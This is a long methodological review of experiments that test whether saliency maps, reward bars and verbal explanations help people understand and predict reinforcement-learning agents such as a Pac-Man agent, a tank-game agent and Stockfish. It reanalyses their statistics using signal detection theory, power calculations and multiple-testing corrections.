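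*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses random effects to compare ways of combining human and AI judgements. Its main model treats the cases that people judged, such as photos of skin lesions, as random draws within each dataset, and some of its other models do the same for the people. *Represented but misread* uses resampling for a similar purpose. It recalculates its results 1,000 to 2,000 times, each time drawing whole groups of related texts at random, so that its confidence intervals account for chance variation in which texts were in the study.

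In the 2018 design, all participants saw a given clip with the same maps, either the right ones or the wrong ones, and no analysis can fully make up for this. If a clip drew many "match" answers, the maps may have fitted it well, or something about the clip, such as very simple play, may have made any maps seem plausible. Showing each clip with its own maps to half of the participants and with a distractor's maps to the other half would separate these explanations without lengthening the sessions.

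### An ROC curve for each participant

Researchers can draw an individual's ROC curve if participants say how sure they are. Towers and colleagues recorded confidence in their 2025 test of goal identification, but the 2018 matching task did not ask for it. Suppose a participant rated each map from 1 ("surely no match") to 6 ("surely a match"), with these invented results:

| Rating | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
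|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching trials (10) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-matching trials (10) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| H if this rating or higher counts as "match" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| F if this rating or higher counts as "match" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If ratings of 4 and above count as "match", H is 0.6, F is 0.4 and accuracy is 60%. The other columns show the results for stricter and looser thresholds. Joining the points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.665, close to the 0.65 of an unbiased person who is right 61% of the time.

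Ratings provide information that yes-or-no answers don't. This participant gave the top rating to three right maps and only one wrong one, so the confident answers were more accurate than the answers overall. But 20 trials are too few to judge one person, since the standard error of this AUC is about 0.12. For the average AUC of 40 participants, the standard error would be about 0.02.

OECS notes that researchers can also combine everyone's ratings into one curve. This method treats each person's answer to each clip as a separate case, including its errors, so the AUC stays near the level of an individual. Iyer and colleagues instead averaged the 40 answers to each clip before drawing the curve, which removed much of the individual error.

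Researchers can also get several points on the curve by testing people repeatedly with different instructions, such as to answer "match" only if they are sure, or "no match" only if they are sure. When researchers aren't interested in bias, OECS recommends showing both options at once and asking which is the signal. This removes the threshold, so plain accuracy is a good measure. A Pac-Man version would show two sets of maps after each clip.

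### What counts as the signal in other studies

Since 2024, several studies of AI explanations have counted hits and false alarms, but with different signals. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats inaccurate and unfair outputs as the signal, so an overseer scores a hit by catching one. Other researchers treat correct outputs as the signal. Swapping the two turns hits into correct rejections and leaves d′ unchanged, but it reverses the sign of c. A trusting person has a positive c under the first definition and a negative c under the second, so values of c from different studies can have opposite signs even when the findings agree.

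Of these studies, the closest to the matching task is about heatmaps for image classifiers. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed 139 people up to July 2022. Participants saw a photo, its true label and an explanation, and judged whether the AI's hidden prediction had been correct. Half of the predictions were correct, and these counted as the signal.

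Five of the six kinds of explanation were heatmaps, made with Grad-CAM, LRP, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. LRP traces the class score back through the network layer by layer. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for the score among parts of the photo. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered photos. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral image to the photo. The sixth kind was a set of confidence scores for the classifier's top three guesses. The table gives the average rates and the values of d′ and c calculated from them.

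| Explanation | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.752 | 0.356 | 69.8% | 1.05 | −0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.784 | 0.579 | 60.3% | 0.59 | −0.49 |
| LRP | 0.748 | 0.583 | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.335 | 0.219 | 55.8% | 0.35 | +0.60 |
| LIME | 0.590 | 0.500 | 54.5% | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.561 | 0.496 | 53.2% | 0.16 | −0.07 |

Grad-CAM and SHAP were less than five points apart in accuracy but had opposite effects on people's answers. With Grad-CAM, participants believed 78% of the correct predictions and 58% of the wrong ones. With SHAP, they believed 34% and 22%. Labarta and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM was among the best methods for helping people trust the AI, and that SHAP helped them most to question it. Both conclusions treat a general tendency to believe or doubt the AI as if it were help. People who saw SHAP heatmaps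 doubted most of the wrong predictions, but they also doubted two-thirds of the right ones, and their d′ was lower than with Grad-CAM. Only the confidence scores, which involve no picture, were clearly better than the rest. The d′ values are approximate because each participant judged just four predictions per method, too few to calculate d′ for each person.

Some studies report hit rates without false-alarm rates. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people looked for defects (the signal) in 200 images of electronic products with the help of an AI. The study reports the hit rate (the share of defects that people found) and precision (the share of flagged products that were defective). Non-experts were more precise when the AI explained its output. However, precision depends on how common defects are, so readers also need the share of defective products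 to work out the false-alarm rate, and from it d′ or c. The AI on its own found 92.9% of defects with a precision of 89.7%. Its false-alarm rate would be about 11% if half of the products were defective, but about 1% if only a tenth were.

Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, apply signal detection theory to explanations without using participants. They study film recommendations explained by statements such as "this film has a feature you like", and treat the explanation as the detector. For one score, the signal is a feature the film really has, and for another, a feature the user really likes. They measure sensitivity with A′, which runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. On the film's features, A′ rose from 0.626 for randomly chosen features to 0.929 for an advanced recommendation method. These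 scores measure whether an explanation is true of the film and the user, not whether it reports what drove the recommendation or whether anyone understands it. Son and Bolton call A′ nonparametric because it does not assume bell curves, but according to OECS, any measure based on a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates carries assumptions of its own.

When people receive AI advice after forming their own view, correct advice can be treated as the signal. Berger and colleagues count a hit when a person who disagreed with the AI adopts its correct answer, and a false alarm when the person adopts a wrong one. Across ten datasets without explanations, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice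 from bad and also reluctant to take any. In 16 conditions with explanations, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people, there was no clear overall change in d′ or c. The explanations included highlighted words, heatmaps and similar examples.

Leaning toward one answer can sometimes help. In a task about spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Berger and colleagues calculate that accepting more of the AI's advice would have improved the results, even if people became no better at judging it. But in the matching task, half of the maps were right and both kinds of mistake counted equally, so participants had nothing to gain from leaning either way.

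*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, March 2026) shows how AI assistance can change people's bias while their accuracy stays the same. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead. The signal was a theme that was present. One group worked without AI. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these received only the recommendations, another also received an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the third also had tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

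The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or d′, but c was lower in all three groups that received recommendations, by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.34 with the explanation added and 0.21 with the exploration tools. These participants needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. In the group without recommendations, c stayed close to the control group's. Benk and Miller treat the shift as a harmful "hidden bias", but the baseline c in their model was 1.16, a strong leaning towards "not present", so a drop of 0.34 would bring people nearer to neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether missing a theme does more harm than reporting one that is absent.

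## Does seeing the map help people predict Pac-Man's next move?

After the matching task in their 2018 study, Iyer and colleagues gave the same 40 participants the harder task of predicting Pac-Man's next move. In each trial, participants watched a new clip that stopped where Pac-Man had to make a crucial move. Half of them then saw three screenshots from the clip, the last showing the moment of decision, and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same three frames. They predicted whether Pac-Man would go up, down, left or right, using answer sheets that marked the directions blocked by walls. They also circled the objects they thought had influenced the move and wrote down their reasons. There were two training trials and ten test trials.

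The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly (SD 12.8 points), and the screenshot group predicted 56.5% (SD 10.4 points). The difference amounts to about one extra correct answer for every seven people in the map group and is not statistically significant. Iyer and colleagues concluded that the maps and screenshots were "equally helpful".

The trials themselves differed much more than the groups did. An F statistic divides the variation between conditions by the variation that chance would produce, and for the ten trials it was F(9,342) = 11.18. The published figures imply that chance contributes a variance of about 0.20 to each right-or-wrong answer, so the standard deviation of the ten trials' accuracies was

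√(11.18 × 0.20 / 40) ≈ 0.24

or 24 percentage points. With an average of 57%, some moves were probably close to obvious, and on others most people were wrong.

The gap between the two groups also changed from trial to trial (F(9,342) = 2.72, p = 0.005). By a similar calculation, its standard deviation was about 23 points, compared with the 14 expected from chance alone. The map group did better on trials 3 and 9, and the screenshot group did better on trial 2.

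### A cherry to the left, dots below

Iyer and colleagues describe only trial 9 in detail. Pac-Man is moving down and can either turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards some dots. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted a left turn, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down, and they circled and wrote about the dark marks below.

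The screenshot group's guess was sensible, since a cherry is worth as much as ten dots. But the agent has only learned which moves tend to bring more reward, not the rules of the game. Iyer and colleagues argue that when several objects give reasons for different moves, people rely on their own ideas about good play, and that the map helps them correct their guesses by showing which objects affected the agent's decision. They expect maps to be most useful when the agent makes what looks like a bad choice, such as running into a ghost.

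The maps may also have improved predictions by making the cherry less tempting, even if nobody learned anything from the shading. The marks on the maps were hard to identify, so participants may not have been able to tell the cherry from the other marks. The map group had seen the cherry in the clip, but the screenshot group could still see it when they made their prediction. The all-grey maps suggested as a control for the matching task would also help here, by separating the effect of the shading from the effect of a less tempting cherry.

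### What "equally helpful" would require

A non-significant difference can mean that two conditions have nearly the same effect, or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call the confusion of the two one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. The difference here was 1.5 points, and with 20 people in each group its standard error is

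√(12.8²/20 + 10.4²/20) ≈ 3.7 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −6 to +9 points. The data are compatible with anything from one fewer correct prediction in every 17 to one more in every 11 when people see the maps.

An experiment of this size could reliably detect only a large effect. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference would have to be between 10 and 11 percentage points, or about one more correct answer per person. If the maps improved accuracy by 5 points, only about one in four such experiments would produce a significant result.

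Equivalence testing can show that a difference is too small to matter. Researchers choose the smallest difference they would care about, then test whether the true difference could be that large in either direction. If they can reject both possibilities, they may call the conditions equivalent. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen bounds. For the prediction task, that interval runs from −4.7 to +7.7 points. The maps and screenshots would therefore count as equivalent with bounds of ±10 points but not ±5, because the maps might be better by more than 5 points.

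There is no universal rule for choosing the bounds, and Tomek and colleagues ask researchers to state and justify them. Ten points seems too generous here, because participants beat chance by only 11 points in the matching task. The interval also reflects only the variation among participants. If we treat the ten moves as a sample of all the moves people might have to predict, the 95% interval widens to about −15 to +18 points, which extends beyond even the ±10 bounds.

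Adding trials would help more than adding participants. With ten trials per person, detecting a 5-point benefit would take about 86 participants per group. But the standard deviations of the scores were 12.8 and 10.4 points, no more than the roughly 14 points that chance alone would produce if everyone were equally skilled. If people really do differ so little in skill, 40 trials each would halve the spread of scores, and a little over 20 participants per group would be enough. A longer test would also cover a wider range of situations.

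### Three trials out of ten

Iyer and colleagues tested the difference between the groups separately on each of the ten trials and found three p-values below 0.05. But even if the two kinds of picture were equally good on every trial, the chance of at least one such result in ten tests would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40).

Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2015) explain two common corrections for multiple testing in *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA*. The sequential Bonferroni procedure, also called Bonferroni–Holm, limits the chance of making even one false claim. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of claims that are false. For ten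 tests, its thresholds rise in steps of 0.005.

| Trial | Group that did better | p-value | Bonferroni–Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | maps | 0.007 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 9 | maps | 0.025 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 2 | screenshots | 0.027 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |

None of the three results passes either test. The p-value for trial 9 also depends on which statistical test is used. If the 25% of the screenshot group who did not answer "left" all answered "down", 12 of 20 people were right with the maps and 5 of 20 with the screenshots. A standard t-test on those counts gives the published 0.025, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives 0.054.

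The overall finding that the gap varied between trials is much stronger. A design with two factors, here group and trial, involves one test for each factor and one for their interaction. The interaction's p-value of 0.005 easily passes the Bonferroni–Holm threshold for three tests. Maps therefore seem likely to be better than screenshots for predicting some moves and worse for others, but the experiment can't show which. Cramer and colleagues warn that an overall test gives the tests that follow it only weak protection against false positives, because a single real effect can make the overall test significant. Similarly, one or two unusual trials could produce the interaction here.

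Researchers rarely made such corrections at the time. Cramer and colleagues found that nearly half of the articles in six leading psychology journals from 2010 used this kind of analysis, and only about 1% of those corrected for the number of tests. Iyer and colleagues would not have needed a correction if they had predicted in advance that a tempting cherry would mislead the screenshot group on trial 9. They similarly suggest that future work identify the situations people misjudge from screenshots and test the maps on those. This would be a good experiment if the researchers chose the situations before seeing how well people do with the maps.

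### Were the predictions better than guesses?

In their 2020 account of the experiment, Lewis and colleagues judge the predictions much more harshly. They write that participants' ability to predict the next action from the maps was "not significantly greater than chance", and that predictions from screenshots were also no better than chance. They give the same averages as the 2018 paper, 58.0% and 56.5%, but don't state the chance level.

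The published averages do not fit the claim that participants did no better than chance on these ten trials. The chance level depends on how many directions were open to Pac-Man in each trial, which neither account gives. With two open directions, the fewest that leave anything to predict, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The standard error of the average is 2.9 points in the map group and 2.3 in the screenshot group, so both averages are 2.8 standard errors above 50% (p ≈ 0.01 in each group). With more directions, chance would be lower and the margin wider. Lewis and colleagues may have meant that the map group did no better than the screenshot group, which is true but a different comparison.

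The number of directions also affects how impressive the scores are. The table uses k, the share of trials on which people would have to know the answer to reach their score if they guessed on all the others.

| Directions open | Chance level | k with maps | k with screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 16% | 13% |
| 3 | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| 4 | 25% | 44% | 42% |

In the matching task, k was 22%, so participants may have found prediction harder than matching, as Iyer and colleagues assume, or they may have been better at it. Three possible directions seems most likely for many of the trials, because a junction in the maze has at least three exits, including the one Pac-Man came from. But if the agent rarely turned back, people could get close to 50% at a junction with three exits just by ruling out a reversal and guessing between the other two directions.

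The harsher view is easier to defend as a claim about moves in general. The trials varied so much in difficulty that, if the ten are treated as a sample, their average has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. The average of 57% is then clearly above chance if chance is 33%, but not if it is 50%. Researchers who repeat the experiment should therefore report the number of open directions for every trial, and ideally how often a simple rule such as "keep going, or else head for the nearest dot" would be right.

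### A map in place of a screenshot

One group saw maps and the other saw screenshots, so the experiment did not measure what a map adds to a screenshot. The screenshots showed the walls and made it clear which marks were ghosts, dots or cherries. The maps lacked most of this but showed how each object affected the value of the agent's move. Iyer and colleagues infer from the similar scores that both kinds of information are valuable. That is possible, since the maps' shading could have made up for what they left out.

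But everyone had just watched the clip. If people based their predictions on the clip and largely ignored the pictures that followed, both groups would again have similar scores. Testing whether either kind of picture helped would require a third group that saw the clip but no pictures.

The screenshot group had also seen saliency maps before. All participants completed the matching task first, which included maps in 22 trials, counting training. Anyone who noticed then that dots were often dark could have used this to predict moves from a screenshot. This may have reduced the difference between the groups, although the low matching scores suggest that most people hadn't learned much from the maps.

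To measure what maps add, researchers could show one group the clip and screenshots, and another group the same material plus the maps. The only disadvantage for the second group would be having more to look at. This design would also be closer to practical use, because a person inspecting an agent would normally have the game screen as well as the map.

In another design, the same people predict twice. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw part of an agent's path and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation, marked any errors they found, and predicted the action again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with explanations from the paper's method as with no explanation or with either of two simpler kinds. This design directly measures how much the explanation helps, although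 people may also improve because they have had longer to think. A group that predicts twice without an explanation would show how much of the gain comes from the extra time.

However, the paper repeats the mistake about non-significant results. People did not predict significantly better or worse with its explanations than with those written by human experts, and the paper takes this as support for the claim that the two perform equally well.

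### Maps drawn for the move in question

A more basic problem is that the object saliency map for the moment of decision probably gave participants a hint about the answer. Each object's weight refers to the value of the action the agent chooses, so the researchers need to know the agent's move before they can draw the map, and that move is what participants have to predict. Iyer and colleagues describe no other way of calculating the weights for the prediction task.

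The strength of the hint depends on the situation. In the invented example from earlier sections, the darkest object on the map for each move lies in the direction of that move. Anyone who followed the darkest mark would predict the move correctly in both cases, without understanding why the agent preferred it. In Trial 9, the dark marks were also below Pac-Man, and the agent went down. In other situations the hint would be weaker. For example, a large reward behind Pac-Man can be dark on every map, because Pac-Man can still turn round and collect it later.

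A hint of this kind should favour the map group and might account for their entire 1.5-point lead, so the lead looks less impressive than it would in a fair comparison. It is also possible that the hint helped but the lack of walls and recognisable objects cancelled out the benefit. The average scores are not enough to separate these effects.

Gyevnar and Towers make the related point that the explanation in any prediction task cannot include the next action, because participants must work it out for themselves. Yet some kinds of explanation need the next action or would be better with it. A sentence that names the action obviously breaks this rule, and an object saliency map also breaks it, though less visibly, through the numbers used to shade it.

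Predicting the agent's next move from a saliency map has limited practical value. The map can't be made until the network has calculated its values for the current screen, and by then the program could simply display the chosen move. Prediction is useful as a test only because people who understand how the agent weighs objects should also be able to predict its moves when they have no map.

Researchers could test that ability directly by having one group study clips with saliency maps and another study the same clips with screenshots only. Both groups would then predict Pac-Man's moves in new clips without maps, so that no map could give away the answer.

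To show people a map while they predict, the researchers could average each object's weights over all the open directions. In the invented example, this gives +27.5 for the energy pill, +15 for the cherry, +5 for the dot and −90 for the ghost. Left and right count equally, so the averages do not depend on the agent's choice. A viewer could still work out that Pac-Man will probably go right, because the pill is on that side and the ghost is on the other, but this would be an inference about what the agent values.

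### Sentences instead of maps

Lewis and colleagues thought people might do better with words, because people prefer explanations that give a purpose, such as turning left to avoid a collision. *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020) also argues for verbal explanations, on the ground that speech is the most natural way to communicate.

Lewis and colleagues wrote a program that turned each map into a sentence by fixed rules. It used only objects near Pac-Man, because the earlier participants had mostly ignored the rest. It ranked ghosts first, then blue ghosts, cherries, energy pills and dots. It also checked whether the move fitted the usual expectation that Pac-Man approaches rewards and avoids ghosts. Each sentence named the direction of the move and then the object that motivated it.

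The 17 people who received these sentences did not differ significantly in accuracy from the 2018 participants on the prediction task, as on the matching task. Words and maps may still not work equally well. If all 17 predicted moves from sentences, and their scores varied as much as those of the 20 people in the map group, the true difference between the two groups would have to be about 12 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

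The comparison was also not randomised. The 2018 participants were students who took part together in class. The 17 came from the wider university community at most about two years later, and were paid. If the paid participants tried harder, that could have raised their scores and hidden a disadvantage of the sentences. Assigning new participants at random to maps or sentences would have avoided the problem.

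The content of the sentences in the prediction task is unclear. If a sentence in the standard form described the move that people had to predict, it would give away the answer. Nearly everyone should then have been right, and the difference from the map group would have been obvious. The sentences may have described the moves before the decision, or named only the attractive object. Lewis and colleagues give one example of the latter, in which the pellets below attract Pac-Man, but it still points fairly plainly to a downward move.

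People did find the sentences more satisfying than the maps. In a separate online survey, Lewis and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate their satisfaction with explanations from 1 to 7, and kept 150 responses. Half of the responses compared the maps with the rule-based sentences, which averaged 5.11 to the maps' 4.89 (p = 0.004). The other half compared the maps with sentences from a neural network trained to imitate the rules, which averaged 5.08 to the maps' 4.93 (p = 0.047).

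The raters always saw the screenshot and the map, with or without a sentence, so the survey measured what the sentence added, whereas the prediction task had not isolated the effect of the maps. The sentence raised satisfaction by at most 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. Because the raters made no predictions, the survey can't show whether the screenshot, map and sentence together would have helped them anticipate Pac-Man's next move.

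## Do maps help prediction in other games, or alongside other information?

In the Pac-Man prediction task, people saw maps drawn for the move they had to predict, and still did about as well as people with screenshots. In an experiment at Oregon State University in September and October 2018, participants predicted each move before seeing its saliency map, so the map could help only by teaching them something useful for later moves. The experiment also tested maps alongside reward bars, another kind of explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reported the main results, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) added data on mental load and on how people made their predictions. Both papers describe the same 124 people.

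### A tank, four quarters and two kinds of explanation

The researchers wrote a small strategy game because commercial ones offer so many possible actions that viewers can miss the events of interest. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map divided into quarters, and at each decision it must attack an object in one quarter. It gains points when enemies lose health or die, and loses points when the tank or a friendly object does. After destroying a target, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. Participants went through 14 decisions.

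An ordinary Q-value is a single number, so it can't show what the agent expects to gain or lose. Reward bars split it by type of reward. The agent has a separate network for each of six types, such as damage to enemy forts or the destruction of friendly ones, and adds up their outputs to get the overall value:

Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + … + Q₆(s,a)

During training, each network learns from its own type of reward only:

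Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s,a) + α[R_c(s,a) + γQ_c(s′,a′)]

R_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The learning rate α was 0.1, so each experience moved the old estimate a tenth of the way towards the new one.

The screen showed a bar for each type of reward for each possible target. Suppose the bars for attacking a big fort are +70 for damage to enemy forts, +60 for destroying them and −20 for damage to friendly forts, and the bars for a small fort are +40, +90 and −45. The totals are 110 and 85, so the agent attacks the big fort. The bars also show that the agent expects a larger reward for destroying enemy forts if it attacks the small fort, but a smaller reward for damaging them and a larger penalty for damage to friendly forts.

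A program made the saliency maps by changing one property of one object at a time and measuring how much the value changed. It turned friends into enemies, big objects into small ones and cities into forts, removed enemy tanks, and raised and lowered health by 30%. There were five maps, one for each property, with brighter colours for larger changes in value. Like the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, they did not show whether the value rose or fell.

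The published statistics imply that 31 people received no explanation (the control group), 31 saw maps, 32 saw reward bars and 30 saw both. None studied computer science or had taken a course in AI, but 97 of the 124 had played strategy games of this kind for at least ten hours. At each decision, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and gave their reason. They then saw what the agent did, along with their group's explanation if it had one.

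People with maps alone saw one row of five maps, for the action the agent chose, while the combined group could look at four rows. Any difference between these two groups could therefore come from the extra maps as well as from the reward bars.

### Describing how the agent works

After the last decision, participants described the agent's method in their own words, and the researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's mental model, or understanding of how the agent works. An answer earned 25 points for each of four basic ideas: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. Subtler insights earned 5 or 10 extra points. Mistakes, such as the belief that the tank tries to preserve itself, reduced the score by up to 15 points. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the answers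 and agreed on 90% of the coding. One researcher then coded the rest.

The combined group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published sums of squares imply a gap of about 23 points, with a standard deviation of 31 points among individuals. The difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all six pairwise comparisons.

Neither maps nor bars alone produced a significant improvement over the control group, so Anderson and colleagues write that the combination was needed to achieve one. But with about 31 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of around 22 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit from either one alone.

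Comparing everyone who saw an explanation with everyone who did not gives a better estimate of what that explanation contributes, because it uses all 124 people. Reward bars raised scores significantly (p = 0.012), by about 14 points if the spread of scores was the same in every group. Maps raised them by about 9 or 10 points, but with p = 0.086, the data are compatible with anything from a tiny drop to a gain of about 20 points. This is weak evidence that saliency maps help people understand an agent, though it is the best in this experiment.

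Having fewer experienced players may have lowered the map-only group's score by a few points. Only 21 of its 31 participants were experienced, compared with 26 of 31 in the control group. In both groups, experienced players tended to write better descriptions (r = 0.31 and 0.44).

The bars, on the other hand, showed the agent's expected score, and participants earned 25 points for saying that the agent maximises its score. Of those who saw bars, 58% (36 people) said this, compared with 16% (10 people) of those who didn't. That difference alone would account for about 10 points of the bars' 14-point advantage. The bars did improve understanding, but more narrowly than the overall score suggests.

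Reward bars also helped some people find a flaw. The agent expected heavy losses from attacking friendly objects, although it did so only when it had no other choice. It had learned its values while still making random moves, some of which hit friendly objects, and it kept those pessimistic estimates after the random moves stopped. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. Anderson and colleagues credit the maps with helping people notice that the agent changed its behaviour when close to death, because 10 of the 15 people who noticed this had seen maps. But about half of all participants had maps, so at least 10 of the 15 would have seen them about 15% of the time by chance alone.

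The extra understanding took effort. On a standard workload questionnaire, the two groups with reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than the group with maps alone (p = 0.007). That result does not show that adding maps to the bars increased the demand further. Timeouts are better evidence that the combination was demanding. Its 30 users ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other 94 people together.

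Anderson and colleagues also found that the combined group felt more time pressure than expected from adding the separate effects of maps and bars (p = 0.015). However, they tested this as if the averages of the other three groups were known exactly. If the spread was similar in all four groups, allowing for the uncertainty in those averages would roughly double the standard error, and the result would no longer be significant.

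### Predicting the next target

The predictions give much less reason to favour any explanation. Anderson and colleagues report accuracy separately for each decision and argue against pooling them, because the differences between situations would cancel out. Those differences are interesting, but an overall average for each group would show most directly whether maps help people predict this agent.

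The decisions varied even more in difficulty than the Pac-Man trials. On four of them, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any help, and nearly everyone was right when only one enemy was on the map. On two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four quarters. On one of these two, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong.

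Reward bars seemed most useful when an enemy tank was on the map. Many participants expected the agent to attack the tank because it threatened a friendly city, but the agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack. The two groups with bars did best on all three decisions involving a tank. One participant with bars reasoned that destroying an enemy base earns more points than destroying a tank. Most people in every group still got the hardest of the three decisions wrong.

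On three decisions, the combined group had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference to too much information. One participant with both explanations tried to weigh the tank's health, whether each object was friend or enemy, and how much health the enemies had. A participant in the control group correctly picked the enemy with the least health.

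That explanation is plausible, but the pattern could also be due to chance. If the four groups were equally good and their order on each decision was random, the combined group would come last and the control group first on at least three of 14 decisions about 10% of the time. Any of 11 other pairings of a best and a worst group could also have stood out in the same way. On a single decision, two groups of this size must differ by roughly 25 percentage points for the difference to be significant. The group with maps alone was the most accurate on five decisions, which is also not far from what chance would produce.

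Participants' written reasons are more informative than the rankings. Anderson and colleagues counted how often participants mentioned the current state of the game and how often they predicted the move by imagining what the next explanation would look like, for example which target would have the tallest bar. The table gives the average count per person, out of 14 decisions.

| Group | Cited the current game state | Imagined the next explanation |
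|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 11.6 | – |
| Maps | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Reward bars | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Both | 10.4 | 3.3 |

People with maps reasoned much like people with no explanation. People with both maps and reward bars used the bars and mostly ignored the maps, and 91% of the explanations they imagined involved only the bars. Some participants may have used the maps without saying so, since a remark about a fort's size or health could come from either the map or the game. But if people had learned a lot from the maps, more of them would probably have mentioned it.

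Accuracy did not improve over the session in any group. As in the Pac-Man study, everyone saw the decisions in the same order, so harder decisions towards the end could have hidden some learning. Still, after up to 13 rounds of explanation, the map group had no clear advantage in predicting what came next.

### Maps as hints for chess puzzles

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) did find a large benefit from one kind of saliency map, but the task was to solve chess puzzles. Puri and colleagues wanted to correct a weakness in the maps of both Greydanus and Iyer, which can highlight an object because it changes the value of the whole position, even if it has nothing to do with the choice of move. In one of the paper's examples, removing White's queen makes every move worse by about the same amount, so the queen gets a strong mark although it plays no part in White's tactic.

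Their method is called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), and it starts by converting the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Here â is the chosen action and the sum runs over all actions. Erasing an object produces a new state s′, and the first part of the score is the fall in the chosen action's share:

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

If an object affects all actions equally, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero. The second part checks whether erasing the object also reshuffles the other actions. It calculates their shares without the chosen action, before and after, and measures the difference between the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are identical. Then

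K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is high only if both are high. An object gets a strong mark if the chosen action depends on it and the ranking of the alternatives does not.

The invented Pac-Man example from the first section shows the difference. The agent turns right, towards an energy pill, because of the ghost on the left. The table gives SARFA scores for Q-values divided by 50, because the exponential would otherwise turn almost every share into 0 or 1. K is always 1 here because there is only one alternative action.

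| Object erased | Share of "right" | Δp | SARFA score | w on the object saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.83 | | | |
| energy pill | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.28 | +50 |
| dot | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.03 | +8 |
| cherry | 0.88 | −0.05 | 0 | +5 |
| ghost | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.69 | −30 |

The cherry gets 0 because SARFA scores run from 0 to 1 and erasing it makes the move to the right more attractive. SARFA gives the ghost the strongest mark and the pill a weaker one, which fits the reason for the turn much better than the object saliency map does. However, this result depends on the choice of 50, because with the original numbers the ghost would score 1 and everything else almost 0.

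Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came with either no map or a map made by one of three methods. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
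| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

If each condition received a quarter of the 600 answers, SARFA's lead over no map is about 2.9 standard errors, without adjusting for repeated answers from the same people and on the same puzzles. The lead is probably real, but the figures need some caution. Puri and colleagues write that maps made with Iyer's method were marginally better than none, but their results table shows players solving less than half as many puzzles with those maps as with no map. They also claim in their introduction that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut the time by 31% compared with existing methods, and neither number follows from the table.

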